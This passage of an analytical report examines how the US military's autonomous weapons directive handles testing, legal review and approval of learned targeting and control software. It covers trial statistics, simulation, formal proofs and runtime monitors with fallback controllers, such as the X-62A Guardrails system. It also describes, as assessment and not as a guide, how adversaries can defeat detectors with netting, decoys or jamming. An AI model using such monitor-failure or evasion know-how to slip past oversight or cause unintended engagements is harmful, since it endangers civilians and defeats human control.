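This requirement is difficult to reconcile with the rest of Section 3. Changes made after the initial operational trials must be verified, validated and tested to make sure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. Suppose that engineers can retrain the gun's network in two days but testers need three weeks to check it. The commander must either keep using a weapon that the enemy can fool or switch to one that hasn't been properly tested. Automated testing, which the directive recommends wherever feasible, would shorten the three weeks, but it can't replace trials against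 people who are trying to fool the new version.

Section 3 of the directive contains no numbers. It requires trials to give "sufficient confidence", and elsewhere the directive lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the subjects for research and development. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for concrete, testable requirements for "all non-AI elements" of these weapons. For AI, the under secretary and the department's digital and AI office must write testable requirements for putting the department's ethical principles into practice. These AI requirements are important, but they don't replace a limit on how often a seeker may mistake a bus for a rocket launcher.

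### What counts as a new operating state

Testing after an update must identify any new operating states, and each new or revised state needs extra tests to establish how the weapon behaves in it. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A state transition matrix describes which states the system can move between. For hand-written control software this is easy to apply. A simple matrix for the gun on the supply vehicle might look like this:

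| From | To safe | To searching | To tracking | To firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | – | Yes | No | No |
| Searching | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Tracking | Yes | Yes | – | Only if the operator approves |
| Firing | Yes | No | Yes | – |

If a programmer adds a state in which the gun fires while the vehicle is moving, the matrix gets a new row and column, and testers know what to examine. If an update lets the gun go from tracking to firing without approval, one cell changes, and the department may require a new operational trial of the whole system. This update would also change the weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous.

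If engineers retrained the network that tells armed pickups from farm vehicles, the gun's matrix would still have the same four states and the same permitted moves between them. But the network's parameters would have changed, and the gun might now track tractors that it used to ignore. If an operating state is just a mode like "searching", retraining never creates a new one, so the rule about new states never applies to the change that matters most. The general rule about testing changes still applies, but it concerns "critical safety features", which the directive doesn't define. A team could reasonably disagree about whether the ability to recognise tractors is one.

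A broader interpretation would include the network's parameters in the vector, so every retraining would create a new operating state. The Congressional Research Service seems to lean towards this interpretation, since it gives machine learning as an example of a change to the operating state that would require a weapon to be tested again. The passage in the directive does not mention machine learning. The broad interpretation is demanding but workable for a frozen model that developers reissue twice a year. A model that learns in use might enter a new state every few seconds, which is too often for any test organisation to retest it.

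Defining states by behaviour would be more practical. Under the directive, testing should identify new states, which suggests that testers might find them in trials as well as on a list of modes. A team could run the old and new networks on the same ten thousand pictures and treat the update as a new state if their results differ by more than an agreed amount. This would catch the tractors only if the pictures included some. The director of operational test and evaluation, who oversees the department's operational trials, decides what further testing a new state needs, so in practice that office's interpretation prevails.

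### How much failure is acceptable

The directive defines failure broadly to include coding errors, broken parts, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations. If an enemy paints a bus to look like a rocket launcher and a missile hits it, the weapon has failed under this definition, even if every component worked as designed.

The most important failures are those that lead to unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. Collateral damage, including civilian deaths, counts as unintended engagement only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

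Programmes must minimise the probability and consequences of failure. The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and specifies that it does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging any target.

Without this clause, a weapon that never fires would have a perfect record, because it would never attack the wrong target. In a hypothetical trial with 100 enemy vehicles and 900 civilian ones, a weapon with a low confidence threshold attacks 95 enemy vehicles and 9 civilian ones. With a high threshold, it attacks 70 enemy vehicles and 1 civilian one. If it never fires, it attacks none. The definition rules out never firing but doesn't help in choosing between the two thresholds. The low threshold leads to attacks on 25 more enemy vehicles and 8 more civilian ones, and whether that is acceptable depends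 on what the enemy vehicles would otherwise have done.

Britain's rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable would at least require the programme to consider whether a better sensor could avoid the eight civilian vehicles at a cost that isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Under the directive, a programme that has reached an acceptable level of risk does not have to look for a better sensor.

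### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Suppose the army wants the armed vehicle to guard a depot at night and fire on intruders without human authorisation. Before formal development, the army needs approval from three senior officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior officer in the US armed forces. Formal development starts at a decision point called Milestone B for a major programme, and after the preliminary design review for others. The army needs approval again before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists supports both reviews.

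| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the necessary capabilities | The weapon, its interface, procedures and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon will stay within the intended time and area, or stop or ask | No separate item |
| People and objects that are not targets | Design and planned use account for the risk | No separate item |
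| Failures | The design minimises them | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist, to a standard that fits the possible consequences | Tests assess performance under realistic conditions and have demonstrated rapid reprogramming |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate and the interface is easy to understand |
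| AI ethical principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first column mostly concerns plans and designs, and the second mostly concerns results. Read literally, the testing row requires officials to verify only that tests "assess" the weapon's performance, not that the weapon reached a particular score. Officials can refuse a weapon that did badly, and under the directive's flowchart a weapon without approval goes no further. But the decision rests on their judgement, which outsiders have little chance to examine. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, although the department must report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on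 their approval and deployment.

A congressional watchdog found that military AI projects, including weapons projects, do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

A weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later change enough to take it outside the original approval. Moving the guard vehicle from a desert depot to a city would probably require new reviews. Retraining its network might also require them, depending on whether new parameters make a "substantially" different algorithm.

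Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, if they select only materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) as targets.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against materiel only.
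- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables drones.

The defensive exemptions make sense where a human would be too slow. A mortar round may be in the air for half a minute, and an operator who had to approve each shot against twenty of them would soon fall behind. A gun that shoots down drones attacking the supply vehicle would also need no senior review if an operator could intervene, unless the gun could also fire at people. Limiting the targets to materiel reduces the danger to people but does not remove it, since aircraft and trucks are materiel and often have people in them.

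An exempt weapon still has to meet Section 3 and pass a legal review. The programme should document why the weapon is exempt before formal development and again before fielding. The exemption mainly removes a check by three senior officials outside the programme on whether the evidence is good enough. The lack of that check could be serious for a semi-autonomous missile with a learned seeker, because its operator may be relying on the seeker for everything that happens after launch.

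In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver covers only the senior reviews, so the testing requirements in Section 3 still apply, as does the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews. Since the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the department has had to notify Congress of any waiver.

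### The legal review

Many countries have lawyers review new weapons, whether or not the weapons have any autonomy. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article leaves the procedure to each state and does not require publication of the result. It binds the United Kingdom, which has ratified the protocol. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policies instead. Directive 3000.09 requires these reviews to consider all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

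The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning that nobody could direct it at a specific military target. For the gun on the supply vehicle, the first two questions are mostly about the ammunition, and a review of the same gun in a soldier's hands would already have answered them. Lawyers can answer the third question for an ordinary artillery shell by looking at how widely the shells scatter around the aiming point. When learned software selects the targets, they also need to know how well it selects them, because every round may land exactly where it was aimed even if the software chose the wrong target.

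Lawyers reviewing an autonomous weapon need to know which people and objects its target selector confuses with one another. They can learn little from an overall accuracy of 98 per cent, because the errors might involve fence posts or ambulances. They need separate error rates for the people and objects that the law protects, including wounded and surrendering soldiers, in each environment where the weapon might operate. They also need evidence that the weapon stays within its limits of time and area, results from trials in which an opposing team tried to make it fire at civilians, and a record of which software version produced all these results.

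No treaty sets a maximum error rate, so the lawyers must use their judgement even when the evidence is excellent. They can approve a weapon for only some circumstances. A seeker that often confuses rocket launchers with buses might be lawful against ships in open water, far from any civilian traffic, but unlawful on a main road. Such a limit is useful only if commanders know about it and follow it. Commanders still make the decisions about a particular attack, such as whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, because nobody can make them years in advance.

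The two-stage legal review fits the timing of trial data reasonably well. Hardly any data exist before formal development, so at the preliminary review lawyers can do little more than examine the design and specify what the trials should measure. If they wait until the full review to ask about surrendering soldiers, the trials may already be over. The directive also requires a legal review when the department modifies a weapon, but it doesn't specify whether retraining a network counts as a modification.

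Time pressure could make these reviews less thorough. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on 5 November 2026 telling military organisations to record any delay or denial of their requests to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". His memorandum keeps the legal reviews and sends completed ones to the department's general counsel through the legal adviser of a counter-drone task force. But the memorandum, as Vincent describes it, doesn't require anyone to record the risk of approving a weapon too soon. Waiting does carry risk when drones are flying over a base, but an official who sees only that risk recorded will tend to hurry.

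### Criticism of the definitions

The oldest complaint is that the semi-autonomous category is too permissive. Gubrud (2015) argued that the 2012 version of the directive gave a "green light" to the immediate development and use of weapons in this category, including those meant to kill people. Gubrud did find the definition of an autonomous weapon helpful because it avoids philosophical arguments about free will. The complaint still applies to the 2023 version, which exempts the same category from senior review, but "green light" is an overstatement because these weapons must pass the trials in Section 3.

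Others object that the key word, "select", is vague. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, asked whether it means anything more than "detect". The 2023 glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target or specific group "for engagement". This partly answers her question, since selecting a tank then means marking it for attack as well as noticing it. In software, though, detection and selection may be a single step, as when a gun fires at everything its network labels "armed pickup" with more than 90 per cent confidence.

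The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* finds the definitions too imprecise because many existing weapons meet more than one of them, depending on their mode. Its example is a system that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. This overlap makes it harder to count autonomous weapons or write a treaty about them. It is less of a problem for approval, because a weapon with an autonomous mode needs the senior reviews even if it has other modes, unless its autonomous use is exempt.

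CSIS goes further in its criticism and proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. One program might pick out targets in satellite images, another match each target to a battery, and a third send the coordinates to a guided missile. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target, and the programs may not look like weapons. But if the operator merely passes along the programs' output, software that no one submitted for review has done most of the selecting.

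Defenders of the directive reply that most of the trouble comes from people misreading it. An article in War on the Rocks, by a former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the text, says that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a basement full of killer robots, while many people inside the department thought autonomous weapons were prohibited. The rewrite was partly meant to correct both beliefs. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and the new working group, but added no major new limits. Before the rewrite, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* argued that the policy didn't need a broad revision but should define newer terms such as "AI-enabled autonomous systems". Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also favours an update over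 a fresh start.

The vagueness of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is partly deliberate. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of judgement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. That is reasonable, since shooting down a mortar round doesn't require as much human involvement as firing at a person. But testers can't check a weapon against a flexible term until someone decides what it means for that weapon, and the directive doesn't require programmes to record that decision as a number or a test.

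The definitions have a different shortcoming for verification and validation. They classify weapons by who selects the target, so a radar-guided gun with hand-written rules falls in the same class as one with a neural network if both fire without operator approval. This has kept the definitions usable through a decade of rapid technical change, but it also means that weapons go to senior review based on how little the operator does rather than how hard it is to gather evidence about the software. A semi-autonomous weapon with a learned seeker may be much harder to test than an autonomous one with simple rules, but only the autonomous one can need the three signatures.

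## How much evidence shows that a learned component is safe

None of the standards and directives described so far specifies how many trials a learned component must pass. Engineers can calculate a number statistically, but only after somebody decides how often the component may fail. Suppose the army decides that the supply vehicle's detector may miss at most one person in 10,000 encounters, where an encounter is one approach to one person.

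### Counting trials without a failure

Testers can work out how many encounters a test needs by considering a detector that is only just unacceptable. If it misses a person with probability p in each encounter, it gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want such a detector to pass at most 5 per cent of the time, so they need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p, n is about 3 ÷ p. For one miss in 10,000, the detector has to get through about 30,000 encounters without a miss.

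Engineers call this zero-failure testing. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), which applies it to programs that sort inputs into two classes, cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. The calculation above gives 22, so the lower figure must depend on evidence or assumptions beyond the runs themselves.

Testers can also allow a few misses, if they plan a longer trial:

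| Misses allowed | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

A team has to choose a row before testing, because starting with the first row and moving down one after every miss gives a bad detector several chances to pass.

A rule of thumb in US defence testing is looser. STAT T&E COE (2013), a centre that advises defence programmes on test statistics, describes the "three times rule", in which testers run a system for three times its required average time between failures and claim 80 per cent confidence if it fails no more than once. In its example, a drone that must average 100 hours between failures flies for 300 hours. A drone that averages exactly 100 hours would pass this trial one time in five. That risk may be tolerable for a fault that delays a flight, but less so for one that kills a pedestrian.

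Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that 95 per cent confidence means that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of a clean trial. It does not mean a 95 per cent probability that the system is good enough, though people often read it that way. If contractors submit a hundred detectors that are all slightly too unreliable, about five will pass even though none is good enough.

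To calculate the probability that a detector is good enough, an assessor also has to state how likely this seemed before the trial. Zhao and colleagues let the assessor state one modest belief, then use the least favourable probabilities consistent with it. An assessor who starts out 80 per cent sure that the miss rate is at most one in 100,000 needs about 17,300 encounters without a miss to become 95 per cent sure that it is below one in 10,000. One who starts out 50 per cent sure needs about 32,700. It is hard to see what would justify 80 per cent for a neural network. Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a vehicle could come from simpler safety subsystems, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. On the supply vehicle, the simpler subsystem would be the laser scanner, not the detector.

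Even a detector that meets the limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters may not be safe enough. If 200 vehicles each encounter 50 people a day, the fleet has 10,000 encounters and can expect about one miss a day. A limit of one in a million would reduce this to about one miss every hundred days, but demonstrating it would take three million encounters without a miss.

### Independent trials from the conditions of use

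The figure of 30,000 holds only if the encounters are independent and testers draw them from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate, and both assumptions are easy to violate.

A camera that records thirty frames a second produces 30,000 frames in about seventeen minutes, but if they all show the same volunteer in the same coat, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Counting encounters instead of frames only partly solves this problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that failures tend to cluster because a system's inputs change gradually, so once it meets inputs it handles badly, it may keep meeting them. For example, a low sun could hide everyone on a road for twenty minutes. Successes can cluster too, so a thousand encounters in one sunny week provide very little evidence about how the system performs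 in rain.

Salako and Zhao found that in some scenarios a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. A possible explanation is that a few isolated failures suggest the trials were independent, while an unbroken run may only mean that the testers kept repeating an easy trial. They also found that if an assessor's confidence is below a certain level before testing starts, even good results will eventually lower it.

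An enemy can break the assumption that conditions of use match those of the trial. If the detector always misses a man lying under camouflage netting, and such men turn up in one trial encounter in 100,000, it has a 74 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 trial encounters without a miss. An enemy who discovers the weakness will use netting every time, and the detector will always miss him. The trial measured an average over many kinds of encounter, but the enemy can pick the worst kind. Jamming and decoys cause the same problem.

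Updating a learned component can also change its failure rate. Zhao and colleagues treat the rate as new and unknown after thorough retraining or a move to another country. An army that retrained its detector every month and wanted the same confidence each time would need about 1,000 new encounters a day.

### What checks on the data can show

Checks on training and test data are much cheaper than road trials and can begin before anyone builds a vehicle. The Department of Defense describes a common practice of setting aside 10 to 30 per cent of the data for testing. Testers then check that the training and test sets are similar and large enough, and use simple statistics and charts to look for duplicates, outliers and gaps. If they count 40,000 training pictures of people standing and 60 of people lying down, they have probably found a weakness.

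False alarms may also come from what engineers call giraffing, in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes and too few pictures without them. If every training picture of a depot gate includes a guard, a detector may report guards at empty gates.

How engineers divide the data into training and test sets matters as much as what the data contains. If they assign video frames at random, nearly identical frames will end up in both sets, and the detector will score well partly because it was trained on almost the same images. Dividing the recordings by day and place avoids most of this overlap.

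Labelling errors limit how accurately a test set can measure a detector's miss rate. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, a set of 30,000 pictures has about thirty wrong labels, whereas a detector at the army's limit would miss only three people in it. Engineers can recheck every picture where the detector and the label disagree. But if the labeller and the detector both overlooked the same man in a ditch, there is no disagreement to prompt a recheck, and the miss counts as a success.

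Developers often fill gaps in their data with synthetic pictures, such as computer-generated images of people in dust. A model trained on these will work on real roads only if they contain the same patterns it relies on in real pictures, and developers usually don't know in advance which patterns those are. The Department of Defense suggests comparing the real and synthetic sets with principal components analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. A large difference suggests a problem with the synthetic pictures, but a close match is less informative because the model may depend on a small detail of real dust that the comparison leaves out.

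Engineers can also check whether the detector gets the right answers for good reasons. A saliency map shows which parts of a picture most influence the output. If the map highlights a volunteer's reflective vest but not the rest of the body, the detector may do badly with soldiers in camouflage, however good its score. All these checks are better at finding reasons to distrust the detector than at establishing how often it will fail.

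### Simulation

Nobody would approve driving a loaded truck at volunteers 30,000 times, and some important encounters, such as a child running out of smoke, are too dangerous to stage even once. Testers can run both in a simulator. In the most faithful simulators, the vehicle's actual software runs in real time on inputs from digital models of its sensors. The Department of Defense warns that tests may miss important failures unless they run the actual software on its intended processors.

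Even crude simulators can be useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) reports a study in which Sotiropoulos and colleagues used a low-fidelity simulation to reproduce all but one of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. But they already knew which bugs they were looking for, and reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one. A person detector is also likely to be more sensitive than most robot software to exactly how the simulated world looks.

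Testers also have to validate a simulator before relying on it. They might stage 500 encounters on a test track, rebuild each one in the simulator with the same distance, clothing and sun angle, and compare how far away the detector first reports the person. If the detector first reports kneeling people at 25 metres in the simulator but only 12 on the track, the simulator is not valid for kneeling people. If the testers staged no encounters in dust, they have no comparison for dust. The Department of Defense accepts that existing methods cannot validate a simulation across conditions that have no live data and where behaviour may be highly nonlinear. Many of the conditions that testers most want to simulate are of this kind.

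Failures in a simulator are therefore more informative than successes. If the detector misses a simulated cyclist at dusk, testers can check on a track whether it also misses a real one in the same light. If it misses none in a million simulated encounters, the formula gives an upper bound of about one in 330,000 on its miss rate, but only inside the simulator. The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, recommended using simulation to explore thousands of cases and then live tests to check that the real system behaves the same way in the difficult ones.

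### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which no number of trials can do. Where formal methods apply, the Department of Defense considers them more convincing than testing.

Formal verification methods apply well to a small network with simple inputs. For example, engineers might replace a hand-written braking controller with a network that takes the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest person, and outputs a braking force. They could try to prove that the network applies at least 90 per cent of full braking for every speed up to 50 kilometres an hour and every distance below twenty metres. In many networks, each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula, and a solver can find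 the weakest braking it produces. But fifty neurons have about a million billion on-off patterns, so verification tools first calculate rough bounds that rule out most patterns and then examine the rest. The tool may find a proof, or a speed and distance at which the network brakes too weakly, or it may run out of time.

The person detector has no requirement that exact, so engineers have to prove something narrower. They can take one picture in which the detector finds a man and prove that it will still find him after any change of up to 1 per cent in the brightness of each pixel. Luckcuck describes a key property of this kind, which is whether a network could classify two inputs differently when they look identical to a human. Such a proof helps against small disturbances, accidental or deliberate, but it doesn't cover the same man after one step to the left, which changes many pixels by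 a lot. Each picture also needs its own proof, so a test set of 30,000 pictures needs 30,000 proofs.

Network size is another obstacle, because in the worst case each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns. In 2018, researchers used the Neurify tool to verify safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons. Later tools can handle larger networks, but the Department of Defense still used this result as its example in 2025, and noted that such a network is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. The department also expects testers to have expertise in these methods, which adds to the cost.

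A proof may not hold exactly on the vehicle's computer. Most formal methods use exact real numbers, whereas many learned models run on low-precision numbers, and the rounding errors can build up. These errors matter most when the proof has little margin.

### Monitors, switching rules and fallback controllers

When engineers can't prove that a learned component is safe, they may still be able to use runtime assurance to limit the harm it can do. This requires a monitor, a simpler system that can take over (the fallback controller), and a switching rule that determines when to override the learned component. The monitor might check whether the input resembles anything in the training data, whether the output is outside its usual range, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the output.

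The Department of Defense says testers must then verify that the monitor can detect in real time when the model is undependable, that control passes promptly to the fallback and back, that the fallback performs the mission adequately, and that the parts don't interact harmfully. If the fallback is a person, testers must also consider fatigue, attention and reaction time. This is a lot of testing, though most of it is on components that are easier to understand than a neural network.

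Choosing the fallback can be the hardest part. Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as quickly as they should, but can't determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier in future, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether. Stopping is usually a good fallback for a delivery van, but it is a bad one for a supply vehicle under fire and impossible for an aircraft in flight.

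The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a programme called Assured Autonomy that aimed to keep checking learning-enabled systems throughout their lives, using formal methods during design and monitors during operation. Ellis and colleagues credit the programme with advancing both, but argue that the remaining gaps will stay unclear until researchers work out how such methods fit into the ordinary engineering process.

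The most detailed military trial of runtime assurance took place in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test experimental flight software. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails, which keeps an aircraft within limits on height, position and g-force. For the limits on height and position, it repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began its backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. The smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path is called h. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

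command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β determines how early the system intervenes. If β is 1, the weight of the backup command rises from 0.7 per cent at a margin of 5 to 37 per cent at a margin of 1 and 100 per cent at zero. The pilot hardly notices the system far from a limit but gradually loses authority as the aircraft approaches it. Singletary and colleagues prove that an aircraft that starts in the safe region will stay there if it behaves like their simplified model, which treats the aircraft as a point and ignores wind.

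The pilots tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but Guardrails kept them within both limits. It passed all 14 test points over five flights. When a pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the measured force exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond to the corrected command. For g-force, Guardrails only caps the command, which is enough in the model because the force never overshoots there.

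Fourteen clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, by the same formula as before. The evidence is stronger than that figure implies, because the pilots were looking for failures and the proof gives a reason to expect similar results at other heights. However, Guardrails was supervising a human pilot, not a neural network. Tests with a learned controller have been more cautious. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network flew a simulated X-62A towards another aircraft, and runtime assurance had to steer it away. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) sets out conditions for a real flight test of a network that flies in formation, including a safety pilot, fixed height limits, a rehearsal of every scenario in simulation, and no adversary.

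Runtime assurance works best when engineers can measure the dangerous condition without relying on the learned component. An aircraft's altimeter can measure low altitude this way, but no instrument on the supply vehicle can measure whether the detector has missed someone. The nearest substitute is another sensor, such as the laser scanner, which can also fail.

### Learned control in a fighter jet

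The X-62A has also flown under the control of learned software, in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. According to DefenseScoop (2024), it made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes how the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

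This was an achievement, since engineers had previously kept machine learning away from flight-critical controls. But officials told Defense News (2024) that the aim was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat, and they would not say how often the AI won. The record supports that narrower claim. Even if none of the 21 flights had needed an intervention, the formula would rule out only intervention rates above about 13 per cent per flight. The result also depended on the safety pilots. If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in little more than a second, so the pilots would have had to judge the danger well before that. An uncrewed version would need another way to make that judgement.

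*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objected that the X-62A flights did not involve real sensors, contested conditions or uncooperative adversaries. The Air Force has since addressed the lack of real sensors. D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that in April 2026, AI agents used data from an infrared sensor pod to fly 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights. The target was a T-38 training jet, according to Ryan (2026) in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. Bennet (2026) adds in *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* that the aircraft followed the AI's commands within limits that its users had set. Tests in which a jet finds its target with its own sensor are much better evidence than tests in which it receives the target's position by radio, but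 intercepting a training jet over a test range is still very different from intercepting an enemy that is trying to hide.

Learned control has spread from one unusual aircraft to a standard F-16. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 with an added autonomy kit, while a pilot on board could take back control with a switch. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI dogfights within visual range as routine and combat at longer range as the next step. DARPA programme manager James Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in real warfare and how far people can trust it there.

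The 21 flights of 2022 and 2023 are also weaker evidence because they tested a series of different systems. Kohler reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across those flights, or nearly 5,000 per flight. According to Defense News, they sometimes loaded new AI software while the jet was in the air. This is a good way to develop software quickly, but the last version had flown much less than the 21 flights combined.

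### Testing again after retraining

Military rules generally require new tests after a significant change. Engineers usually start with regression testing, in which they rerun old test cases on the new version and look for new failures. With hand-written code, they can often rerun only the tests for parts that the change could affect. But retraining may alter every parameter in a network, so they have to rerun every test.

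A new detector can be better overall but worse for one group of people. Suppose the old detector missed 14 people in 30,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 6. The new one finds ten people whom the old one missed, but misses two whom the old one found. If the two detectors were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the new one is probably better overall. But if both of the newly missed people were in wheelchairs, and the recordings include only 40 encounters with wheelchair users, the new detector misses one in twenty of them. Testers can catch this by setting a separate limit on the miss rate for each group. They also need enough cases in each group, since 40 encounters without a miss rule out only miss rates above about 7 per cent.

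Old test cases also lose value with use. If developers train twenty versions and keep the one with the best score, some of its advantage will be luck, even if no test picture leaked into the training data. A regression test also covers only situations somebody has already recorded. It can show that the new detector still finds everyone in last year's encounters, but not that the detector has begun to miss people carrying a new type of shield. Testers therefore need fresh encounters for each release as well as the old ones.

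Zhao and colleagues offer a way to count part of the old version's record towards the new version, if an assessor has grounds for believing that the new version is probably no worse. A good regression test provides some grounds, though weaker ones for a neural network than for ordinary code, because the effects of retraining are so unpredictable.

Distribution shift can make new tests necessary even for a frozen model. The Department of Defense recommends detecting it by comparing recent inputs with the original test data. For the supply vehicle, that means carrying equipment to record camera images during operations. This equipment adds weight and cost but doesn't help the mission. Programmes often remove such equipment before fielding, but the department thinks they should have a reason to keep it on AI-enabled systems.

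### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

Leahy and colleagues consider a requirement that a vehicle should have fewer than one accident per million hours in daylight on major highways. Demonstrating this directly, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three million hours without an accident. A thousand vehicles would have to drive eight hours a day for a year before anyone had verified that they were safe. Engineers instead divide the requirement into smaller ones for the sensors, the controller and the brakes, and gather evidence for each. They then have to explain in a safety case why meeting the smaller requirements means meeting the original one.

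Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards can badly understate the risk if they tend to fail together, even when trials have measured each rate accurately. Suppose a supply vehicle's detector misses one person in 10,000, and its laser scanner fails to stop the vehicle for one person in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both happen together in one encounter in ten million. But dust can blind cameras and scatter laser light. If half of the detector's misses happen in dust, and the scanner fails in half of those, the combined rate is at least one in 40,000, which is 250 times worse. Testers therefore need to find out how well the scanner performs when the detector fails, which is rare because the detector is designed to be reliable. They could create more of these encounters by switching the detector off in dust, smoke and rain and testing the scanner alone.

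The other kinds of evidence support different steps of the argument. A data audit can justify the claim that the test pictures cover the depot roads. Proofs can show that the braking controller always reacts to a reported person, and validated simulations can extend the track results to more combinations of distance and clothing. The Department of Defense would also want evidence about the model's users, because it counts a model as trustworthy only if they will dependably use it correctly. A safety case for the supply vehicle would be incomplete if drivers in the same convoy had learned to switch off a scanner that stopped the vehicle too often.

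Assessors have no agreed way to turn this mixture of evidence into a single failure rate. They can calculate the failure rate that 30,000 encounters without a failure would support, but not how much a careful data audit should change that estimate, or how many trials a proof about pixel brightness replaces. Two competent assessors could read the same safety case and reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. Leahy and colleagues describe a dynamic safety case, in which requirements and evidence change after deployment. This would keep the argument current but would not settle the disagreement between assessors.

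The larger gap is between the conditions that testers sampled and those the vehicle will encounter. On depot roads, the army can narrow this gap by keeping the vehicle out of snow until someone has tested it in snow. Near an enemy, the army has much less control over the conditions, and the responsible official has to accept the remaining risk without a numerical estimate of it.

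## How self-driving vehicles are judged safe, and what their crashes show

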